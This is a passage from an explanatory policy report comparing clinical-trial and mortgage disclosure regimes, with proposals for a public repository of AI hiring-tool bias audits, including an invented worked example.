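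A team at Oxford University used those fields to build the FDAAA TrialsTracker, a public website named after the law's initials. Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker Milestones* (2018) gives its launch date as 19 February 2018, weeks after the first results fell due under the new regulations. The software downloads the whole registry and removes every trial that does not yet owe results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), applied the method to the registry as it stood on 16 September 2019:

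| Step | Trials removed | Trials left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the whole registry | n/a | 316,342 |
| Remove trials the law does not cover | 294,817 | 21,525 |
| Remove trials not yet due | 16,650 | 4,875 |
| Remove trials with official permission to delay | 666 | 4,209 |

The software then checks whether each remaining trial has results. If researchers took the last main measurement on 10 March 2018, the results were due by 10 March 2019. If the entry gives only "March 2018", the software uses 31 March, the latest possible date. It leaves out trials when missing information makes it unclear whether results are due, including trials whose coverage depends on a field that ClinicalTrials.gov keeps confidential for commercial reasons. The tracker will therefore miss some overdue trials, but it should rarely list a sponsor's trial as overdue by mistake.

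A sponsor cannot easily blame a false alarm on an out-of-date entry, because the law also makes sponsors responsible for keeping their entries accurate.

The 4,209 trials provide a denominator for calculating compliance, which researchers in New York could not find for hiring software. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 trials (40.9%) and at some point for 2,686 (63.8%), leaving 1,523 without results. After adjusting for other features of the trials, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and other non-industry sponsors. The US government reported on time least often, for 31.4% of its trials. Sponsors with many registered trials did much better than those with few, which suggests that many late results reflect poor administration more than a wish to hide bad news.

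The denominator still excludes unregistered trials, which is why the journals' registration rule matters to the law. DeVito and colleagues also checked only whether results were present, but they cite earlier research that found registry results were generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than those in journals.

### Enforcement and the 2026 reminders

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each trial. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record that the FDA had fined anyone. The estimate is theoretical, since daily fines apply only after a sponsor ignores a formal notice. The FDA told the researchers it preferred voluntary compliance.

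The FDA was slow to send notices too. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that researchers used a freedom of information request to obtain 58 preliminary notices sent between 2013 and April 2021, the month the agency sent its first formal notice. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, later counted five formal notices and still no fines, and petitioned the FDA to do more. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to commit to penalties.

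On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. According to TranspariMED, another campaign group, the FDA had never before contacted most of these institutions about the duty. The FDA (2026) said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the reporting requirement had no results on the registry. The Oxford figure for 2019 was 36%, so reporting may have improved, but the two analyses used different methods. The FDA's announcement did not give the share of results submitted on time.

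Goldacre had called for public audits in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015), partly in the hope that publicity would work where regulators did not act. The evidence that it does is mixed. After a year, the Bennett Institute said in *FDAAA TrialsTracker* that many sponsors were using its trackers to get their trials reported. But the share of results posted on time stopped rising in July 2018, five months after the tracker's launch, and was still flat in September 2019. The share might have fallen without the tracker, but there is no comparison group to test this.

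*Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* describes a similar use of registry data, a website that scores German university hospitals on seven practices, including registering trials in advance and reporting results.

### A record of each mortgage application

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires most mortgage lenders in metropolitan areas to report their lending every year and make the data public. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, runs the system. Small lenders are exempt, and the CFPB set the 2026 threshold for banks at $59 million in assets. Since 2018, many lenders that make fewer than 500 loans a year have also been allowed to omit some details.

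Each row in a lender's register describes one application, approved or refused. It gives the size and purpose of the loan, the value and neighbourhood of the property, and the applicant's income, age, sex, race and ethnicity. It also records the outcome and up to four reasons for a refusal. Because the register includes refusals, a reader can calculate how often a lender refuses applicants.

All lenders use the same file format, which the government publishes in advance. They upload their registers to one website, review the possible errors it flags, and certify the data, as Orrick's *CFPB launches 2025 HMDA database platform* (2026) describes. Lenders with at least 60,000 applications and loans in the previous year must file quarterly. These checks miss some mistakes, such as an entry in the 2019 data that listed a loan at more than 61 million percent of the home's value.

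The public once had to request a register from each lender. CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* notes that all the registers are now online in one place. Federal regulators also combine them into a national dataset, which covers 4,782 lenders for 2025 (FFIEC, 2026). Researchers can download the whole file, and people with less technical skill can use a tool that filters it.

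### The Markup's analysis of 2.4 million applications

Journalists have used HMDA data since at least 1988, when The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that lenders made five times as many loans in white neighbourhoods as in black ones with similar incomes. Lenders have long objected to such comparisons. After the reporter Emmanuel Martinez published a similar investigation in 2018, they said that the data lacked three things they considered before making a loan:

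- the applicant's debt payments as a share of income
- the size of the loans as a share of the property's value
- the applicant's credit score.

In 2019 the government began to publish the first two because of a law passed after the financial crisis. In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021), Martinez, by then at the technology news site The Markup, tested whether they explained the gap. He started with more than 17 million records from 2019 and kept only applications for ordinary mortgages, without government insurance, from people buying a home to live in, where the lender had either made or refused the loan. This left 2,433,071 applications.

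He then used logistic regression, a method for estimating how several factors affect a yes-or-no outcome. If p is the probability that a lender refuses an application, the model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a characteristic of the application, and its b measures the effect of that characteristic when the others stay the same. The model had 17 variables, including race, income, loan size, the two newly published ratios and the type of lender. The odds of refusal are p / (1 − p), and eᵇ is the odds ratio, the number by which a characteristic multiplies those odds.

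| Applicants | Odds ratio for refusal, compared with white applicants |
|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 |
| Native American | 1.7 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.5 |
| Latino | 1.4 |

The Markup described the first result as black applicants being "1.8 times as likely to be denied", which is slightly too strong because 1.8 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. Suppose lenders refuse 10% of white applicants with certain characteristics. Their odds of refusal are 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.2 for similar black applicants, which is a probability of about 17%, or 1.7 times as high. The two ratios differ much more when the odds ratio is high. Applicants whose debt payments took at least half their income had an odds ratio of 45.6 compared with those in the best category. If lenders refused 5% of the best group, they would refuse about 71% of the other, which is 14 times the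 rate.

Martinez also ran the model for 959 local areas and found at least one group with an odds ratio of 1.5 or more in 89 of them. Most of the others had too few applications to give a meaningful result. In Chicago, the odds ratio for black applicants was 2.5. Among the 72 largest lenders, 26 had statistically significant gaps, and The Markup named seven with some of the widest gaps. Readers of New York's bias audits could not make such a comparison, because the audits do not describe the applicants' qualifications.

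### The missing credit scores

The industry replied that the analysis still left out credit scores and credit histories. Lenders report the scores to the government, but the CFPB removes them from the public file to protect applicants' privacy. The Mortgage Bankers Association added, in a statement carried by RISMedia, that regulators say gaps in HMDA data alone cannot be used to assess fair lending. All seven lenders responded, and several disputed the findings. Fairway, for example, said it had taken credit into account in its own analysis, which outsiders could not check, and had found no significant gap.

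The objection is reasonable. Among applicants for a common type of conventional mortgage in 2019, the median credit score was 724 for black applicants and about 35 points higher for white applicants. If lenders refuse people with lower scores more often, some of that effect will show up as an effect of race in a model that leaves out scores.

Martinez answered that the CFPB, which can see the scores, had accounted for them and still found higher refusal rates for people of colour. According to a copy of The Markup's article published by News 12, José Loya, a planning professor who reviewed the method, told The Markup that lenders used to say the gaps would disappear once researchers had applicants' financial details. Researchers now had two of the three missing details, and the gaps remained.

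Researchers with access to the confidential file have since tested the third. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022) reports that an economist at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found smaller gaps when he included credit scores. Refusal rates for black and Hispanic applicants were still 2 to 3 percentage points higher. The Minneapolis Fed's *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities* likewise found that gaps in approval remained after accounting for the reasons lenders gave.

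The industry was therefore right that the public data exaggerated the gap, but credit scores did not explain all of it. The remaining difference does not prove discrimination, because even the confidential file omits some of what lenders consider. The debate still progressed, because each side could name a specific variable that someone could eventually test.

### How the two mandates compare

| | Clinical trials | Mortgages |
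|---|---|---|
| Who must file | The sponsor of each covered trial | Most lenders in metropolitan areas, above certain sizes |
| Identifier | A public registration number for each trial | A loan identifier, left out of the public file |
| Penalties | Over $10,000 a day, but no known fines | Fines, including $12 million for Bank of America in 2023 |
| Privacy | Results are totals for groups of patients | No names; the public file also omits addresses, dates and credit scores |
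| Time to build up use | About ten years from the 2007 law to reliable compliance figures | 13 years from the 1975 law to the Atlanta investigation |

A registration number lets a reader follow a trial from its plan to its results and any journal article that cites the number. Mortgage researchers have no public equivalent. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, wants the CFPB to publish the loan identifier and credit scores so that outsiders can detect abuses such as lenders pushing people to refinance repeatedly.

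Publishing more would increase the risk to applicants. If only one house in a neighbourhood sold for about $900,000 in a given year, a neighbour could match the sale to a row in the public file and learn the buyer's approximate income. The Philadelphia Fed's *Mortgage Fairness Explorer* explains that, as a compromise, the government keeps a fuller version for regulators and researchers inside the Federal Reserve System. Journalists can use the public file to find a gap, but they have to rely on someone with access to the fuller version to test the explanation.

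The Bank of America fine was for inaccurate reporting. Hundreds of its loan officers had reported that applicants declined to state their race or sex, although the officers had not asked them.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Lenders have complained for years about the cost of HMDA reporting. The American Bankers Association told the CFPB in 2018 that new rules had raised the number of required data fields from 39 to 110. In March 2026 President Trump ordered the CFPB to reduce the reporting burden and better protect borrowers' privacy, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

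The order did not change what lenders must file. *Executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) casts doubt on whether the CFPB has the legal power to exempt more lenders by regulation. A few months earlier, the CFPB (2025) asked for renewed approval to collect the data. The number of lenders in the national file fell from 4,908 for 2024 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) to 4,782 for 2025. Bank mergers or a drop in lending by small firms could explain this fall of under 3%, so it is not evidence that lenders have stopped complying.

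The CFPB has already cut back much of a newer mandate for small-business loans. In May 2026 it raised the reporting threshold from 100 loans a year to 1,000 and removed five types of information, including the reasons for refusals and pricing details. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026) says the rule also excludes farm loans. Researchers who want to repeat The Markup's analysis for small businesses will have fewer lenders to study and less information about each application.

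### Why AI systems are harder to count

People can usually agree on how many clinical trials or mortgage applications there are, even if they disagree about whether the law covers a particular one. A trial has one lead sponsor, a written plan and an end date, and a mortgage application has one lender and one outcome.

Unlike a clinical trial or a mortgage application, an AI system has no clear boundary. Suppose a bank uses one language model in a customer chatbot, a fraud filter and a tool that processes loan applications, and updates each every month. A register could reasonably count one model, three systems or 36 versions in a year. US federal agencies already disagree over whether to list much simpler software, such as the programming language R. A law could define the unit, but vendors and agencies could then combine or split their systems to suit the definition.

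It is also harder to decide when disclosures about hiring software should be due. TrialsTracker can calculate a deadline because each trial has a completion date, but an employer may use the same hiring software for years while the vendor keeps changing it. An annual audit describes the software that produced last year's data, which may differ from the version assessing this year's applicants.

Decisions are easier to count than systems, because a lender's final decision can be recorded the same way however often its software changes. HMDA data already cover many algorithm-assisted decisions, since lenders commonly use automated underwriting software that recommends whether to approve a loan. The public file lists the software used for each application and the lender's final decision, but the CFPB withholds the software's recommendation, which loan officers can override. Readers can therefore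 measure the gap in approval rates between black and white applicants, but they can't tell whether the software or the loan officer caused it.

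## How to build an AI disclosure repository that researchers would use

A repository needs a clear unit to count, and "an AI system" is too vague. Gerchick and colleagues faced this problem when they turned New York's bias audits into a dataset, and they defined an audit as one combination of employer, vendor, year, auditor, tool and job. A repository could similarly count one employer's use of one version of a tool for one kind of job as a single unit. Two people could usually agree on how many of these there were, even if they disagreed about the number of AI systems.

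### What researchers have asked for

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws that require audits:

- a central repository, and a standard web address for the copy on each employer's own site
- permanent access to old audits
- a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number
- results for more groups, such as by age and disability
- more access to the software for auditors
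- analysis of applicants whose sex or race is unknown
- an explanation of how auditors pooled the data, and results for the pass marks that employers really use
- published rules for how auditors reach an overall verdict
- an account of who at the company reviews the results and decides what to do
- active enforcement, including a duty to register an audit before using the tool.

They admit that many of these would be hard to carry out and that all ten together would probably not be enough to make audits effective.

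Blankvoort and colleagues reached similar conclusions from the EU's training data summaries. They suggest that the AI Office host every summary on one portal, with an online form to guide developers. They also suggest that each summary link to earlier versions and state whether the model is new or a modified version of another, and that developers write that a section does not apply instead of leaving it blank. In the meantime, they have set up a small unofficial repository, a public website with the summaries they found and each summary's score.

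Shen and colleagues also want a common format and a single website. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed standard transparency reports for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, based on social media platforms' transparency reports. A related project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores developers partly on ten indicators about their data. Shen and colleagues note that the index makes developers easier to compare, but say it is unclear what publishing each item is supposed to achieve.

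None of these proposals is based on asking a wider group of researchers what they need. Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their ideas with copyright holders, campaign groups or regulators, and they recommend workshops to find out whether these groups understand the form.

### Ten design choices

Most of the evidence for the choices below comes from disclosures about other things, such as company accounts and mortgages.

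| Design choice | Tested or only proposed? |
|---|---|
| Central filing | Tested, with measured benefits |
| List of covered parties with signed declarations | US agencies use a version; untested for companies |
| Lasting identifiers | In use, but nobody has isolated the effect |
| Old versions kept | In use, but nobody has isolated the effect |
| Automatic rejection of malformed entries | In use; catches some errors |
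| Bulk download with a codebook | In use, and much research has followed |
| Tiered access | In use, with mixed results |
| Published usage logs | In use for company filings |
| Automatic lists of late filers | In use; effect on lateness unclear |
| Penalties | In use, with mixed results |

With central filing, covered parties upload their documents to one official website, which publishes them. The government pays to build and staff the site, but employers that already have to publish have little extra work. The best evidence for central filing comes from company filings, which became more useful once the SEC put them on EDGAR.

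A central website still cannot show which filings are missing unless the agency knows who should have filed. The agency could use payroll tax records to list employers above a certain size and require a reply from each of them every year. An employer with no covered tool would sign a declaration saying so and name any hiring software it considers exempt. If the list has 10,000 employers, of which 600 file an audit, 8,900 sign a declaration and 500 do not reply, the agency has 500 definite violations to pursue. If the declarations are true, between 55% (600 of 1,100) and 100% of covered employers filed an audit, depending on how many of the 500 are covered. At 15 minutes each, the declarations would take employers about 2,200 hours in total. The nearest precedent is the rule that US agencies without AI must post a notice saying so.

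Lasting identifiers are numbers for each vendor, tool, version and employer that stay the same when a name changes. They are easy to issue, but somebody has to decide when an update counts as a new version. One possible rule is to count any change that could alter an applicant's score. Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to interpret changes in results between 2023 and 2024 because, without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether the tools had changed. Registration numbers provide a similar benefit in clinical trials by connecting each trial's plan to its results.

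The repository keeps old versions by giving each new filing its own address and leaving the previous one in place. In New York, by contrast, employers overwrote their old audits. Storage is cheap, but the agency needs a way to mark a mistaken record as corrected without deleting it. In their study of platforms' reports, Trujillo and colleagues also suggest registering a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would reveal any later alteration.

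A submission format could reject malformed entries, such as a blank field or a record in which more people advanced than applied. The mortgage data system already runs checks of this kind. Some of the New York audits gave selection rates that did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, an error that software would have caught at once. Gerchick and colleagues had to write code to extract tables from the audits, and copied some figures by hand. Apart from the expense of the software, the main drawback is that a rigid form has no place for unusual but honest answers, so it should allow documented exceptions such as Snapchat's for the language of photos.

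The repository offers all its records for bulk download as one file, with a codebook that defines every field and notes when a definition changed. Writing the codebook takes longer than hosting the file, because the agency has to settle questions such as what counts as an "automated" decision. The EU's database of moderation decisions, which anyone can download, has attracted much more research than the bias audits.

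Under tiered access, the public sees totals, approved researchers can analyse individual records in a secure system, and inspectors can see everything. Staff must vet applicants and check what they publish. This can work, as it did with mortgage data, where researchers with confidential access were able to test whether credit scores explained the racial gap. But it can also be slow, as it has been under the EU's system for platform data.

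Usage logs would show how many times each record was viewed and downloaded. Servers collect this information anyway, so the main difficulty is protecting readers' privacy. An employer that saw a law firm's internet address in the logs would know who was investigating it, so the agency should publish only totals, after a delay. Company filings show why usage data is worth publishing, because their logs let researchers check a claim that nobody used the machine-readable versions.

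Once every record has a due date, software can publish a daily list of late filers. This takes little effort, but a wrong entry could harm an innocent company, so the list should leave out doubtful cases. The clinical trials tracker successfully publishes such a list, although there is no clear evidence that it has made sponsors report on time.

Enforcing penalties takes investigators and lawyers, as well as a fine set in law. Shen and colleagues recommend making one agency responsible, giving it enough resources and setting penalties in proportion to the violation. A large fine in law was not enough for clinical trials, where many sponsors missed their deadlines and the regulator fined nobody. Gerchick and colleagues propose a duty to register tools before use, which would at least make it illegal to run a tool that has no record.

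### A record for an invented hiring tool

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells RankCV, which scores job applications from 0 to 100. A hospital, a shop chain and a bank all use version 3.1 to choose office staff. Larkfield files the shared part of the record once. It gives the vendor's number (V-017), the tool's number (T-204), the version, its release date of 10 January 2027, the information the score is based on and what has changed since version 3.0. Each employer then adds its own part:

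| Field | Hospital | Shop chain | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer number | E-101 | E-102 | E-103 |
| First use of version 3.1 | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Source of data | Own applicants, to December 2027 | Own applicants, to December 2027 | Own applicants, to December 2027 |
| Auditor number | A-11 | A-11 | A-35 |
| Score needed to advance | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Women who advanced / applied | 200 / 400 | 300 / 1,000 | 50 / 500 |
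| Men who advanced / applied | 100 / 200 | 320 / 800 | 100 / 500 |
| Sex unknown: advanced / applied | 10 / 20 | 21 / 60 | 8 / 50 |
| Impact ratio for women | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Same ratio under version 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.88 | Not used |
| Record due | 31 January 2028 | 31 January 2028 | 31 January 2028 |
| Record filed | 20 January 2028 | 28 January 2028 | 15 March 2028 |
| Signed by | Head of personnel | Head of personnel | Head of personnel |

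A real record would also have results by race and for each combination of race and sex.

A researcher could first compare the same tool's results at different employers. The results differ, and women do worst where the required score is highest. A pooled audit of the kind New York allows would hide this. Across all three employers, 550 of 1,900 women and 520 of 1,500 men advanced, a ratio of about 0.84. That is above the four-fifths line, although two of the three employers are below it. The required score is not necessarily the cause, because the employers' applicants may differ in other ways. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report gaps at every possible score, which would help separate the two explanations.

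Researchers can also use the record to check whether results changed after an update. The shop chain's ratio fell from 0.88 to 0.75 with version 3.1, while the hospital's barely changed. If most of Larkfield's other customers had a fall similar to the shop chain's, the update would be the likely cause.

The third question is whether employers with bad results file late. The bank had the lowest ratio and filed 44 days after the deadline. One case can't show a pattern, but a repository with hundreds of employers would let researchers test for one.

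The record contains nothing about qualifications, so it cannot show whether the women who failed to advance were as well qualified as the men who did. Mortgage lenders similarly objected that their data left out credit scores. Comparing qualifications would require individual applications, which belong in the tier for approved researchers.

### Why format checks miss false entries

If the bank reported that 90 women had advanced when the true number was 50, its impact ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. The upload form would accept the record because 90 out of 500 is a possible result. The EU's Transparency Database also has a fixed format, and it accepted X's implausible statements.

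A second source can expose the problem. Larkfield's servers may also record how many applicants reached the bank's required score. If Larkfield reported its own totals, the repository could compare its count of 50 with the bank's 90. The comparison would not show which figure was wrong or reveal applicants missing from both. Comparing a platform's report with its statements has the same limits.

An inspector could check the claim by choosing ten of the 90 applications at random and finding out what happened to each. If 40 of the 90 women had not advanced, the chance that all ten files would look correct is only about 0.2%. Large falsehoods are therefore easy to detect, as long as the inspector has a legal right to see the files. Small ones require larger samples, and applicants whom the bank left off its list would not appear in any sample.

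Tessa and colleagues propose a similar method, checking platforms' statements against the moderated content, but they have not tested it. Shen and colleagues advise legislators not to require information that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify it.

### The EU's planned database of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires companies to register AI systems for certain sensitive purposes, including hiring, in a central database before putting them into use. Most of the information will be public, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*, an official guide to that part of the Act. The non-public sections cover real-world tests and systems for policing, migration and border control. Systems for critical infrastructure go in national registers instead.

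Vendors must register their systems and public bodies must register their use of them, but private employers do not have to register their use. The database would therefore list RankCV, and the hospital if it were public, but not the shop chain or the bank. Researchers could not use it to compare results between employers.

The database does have a version of the signed declaration. Vendors must register a system that has one of the listed purposes even if they judge that it poses no significant risk. The Commission originally proposed dropping this duty, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, kept the duty, but the entry no longer has to summarise the vendor's reasons or list the countries where the system is available. Vendors must still write down their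 assessment, which national authorities can request. Outsiders will be able to count the vendors that claim an exemption but will have little basis for judging their claims.

The start date for registration is unclear. The amending regulation delayed the main rules for systems with these purposes until 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. But it did not delay the separate article that creates the duty to register. A press report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* says that registration appears to have been delayed until the second half of 2027, although the unchanged article could mean that companies had to register by 2 August 2026.

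### Trade secrets and gaming

Larkfield's record contains no source code or training data, so it would be of limited use to a competitor. The score each employer requires is more sensitive, and the agency could reserve it for approved researchers. A company that wanted to withhold anything else should have to name the field and explain the harm from disclosing it, which xAI failed to do when it challenged California's training data law. The agency would need staff to rule on these claims, and if it accepted them too easily, little would remain in the public tier.

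Auditors need more access than the public does. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting them run any tests they like on the vendor's servers, without seeing the model's internal parameters.

Gaming is harder to prevent, because employers will know which figures researchers check first. An employer could lower its required score for the audit period, but this would be less useful if it had to publish the counts at every score. It could also divide its jobs into categories so that some groups were too small to report, which stable job categories would help prevent. Or it could look for a lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" various standards, but no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Employers may not have posted the failures. A repository would help if auditors had to file every audit they completed.

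### Legal risk and safe harbours

An employer with a bad audit may be better off breaking the disclosure law. Let p be the chance that the authorities catch an employer that hides its audit, and F the fine. Let q be the chance that publishing leads to a successful claim for discrimination, and L its cost. If the employer considers only money, it will hide the audit when

pF < qL

Suppose F is $500,000, close to the most a company could be fined in New York for a year without an audit, and L is $365,000, the amount of the first federal settlement over hiring software. If p is 2% and q is 10%, hiding the audit costs $10,000 on average and publishing it costs $36,500. The probabilities are invented, but they show how hiding the audit can be cheaper even when the fine is larger than the settlement.

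One solution is to raise p. If signed declarations and inspections increased it to 20%, hiding the audit would cost $100,000 on average, and publishing would be cheaper.

Another option is to reduce L with a safe harbour, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. For example, a law could bar the use of a published audit as evidence against the employer for one year if the employer filed on time, reported accurately and was fixing the problem. Under American fair-lending law, a lender that voluntarily tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds can generally keep the results out of lawsuits, but it loses this protection if it publishes them. A safe harbour for bias audits would instead have to protect employers that publish.

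A safe harbour for published bias audits would deprive rejected applicants of some of the best evidence for their claims. A narrower version could protect employers only from government fines and leave applicants free to sue, but it would do less to encourage publication. These safe harbours are still only a proposal, so it would make sense to try one for a few years and see whether more low ratios appeared in the repository. Raising the chance of detection seems the better first step, because it takes nothing away from the people the law is supposed to protect.

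### The burden on small firms

Shen and colleagues warn against rules that overburden small companies while leaving large ones unchanged. But the four labelled training data summaries that Blankvoort and colleagues found all came from smaller organisations. Small developers can evidently produce these summaries, although these four may have been unusually keen on openness.

A repository could reduce the work by having vendors file the shared part of each record, so that employers add only their own dates and counts. It could also exempt the smallest employers from audits, as the mortgage rules exempt small lenders, partly because impact ratios are unstable when there are few applicants. If one of four women and two of four men advance, the ratio is 0.5, but one more woman advancing would make it 1. Exempt employers should still sign the yearly declaration, because otherwise nobody could tell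 them from employers that had ignored the law.
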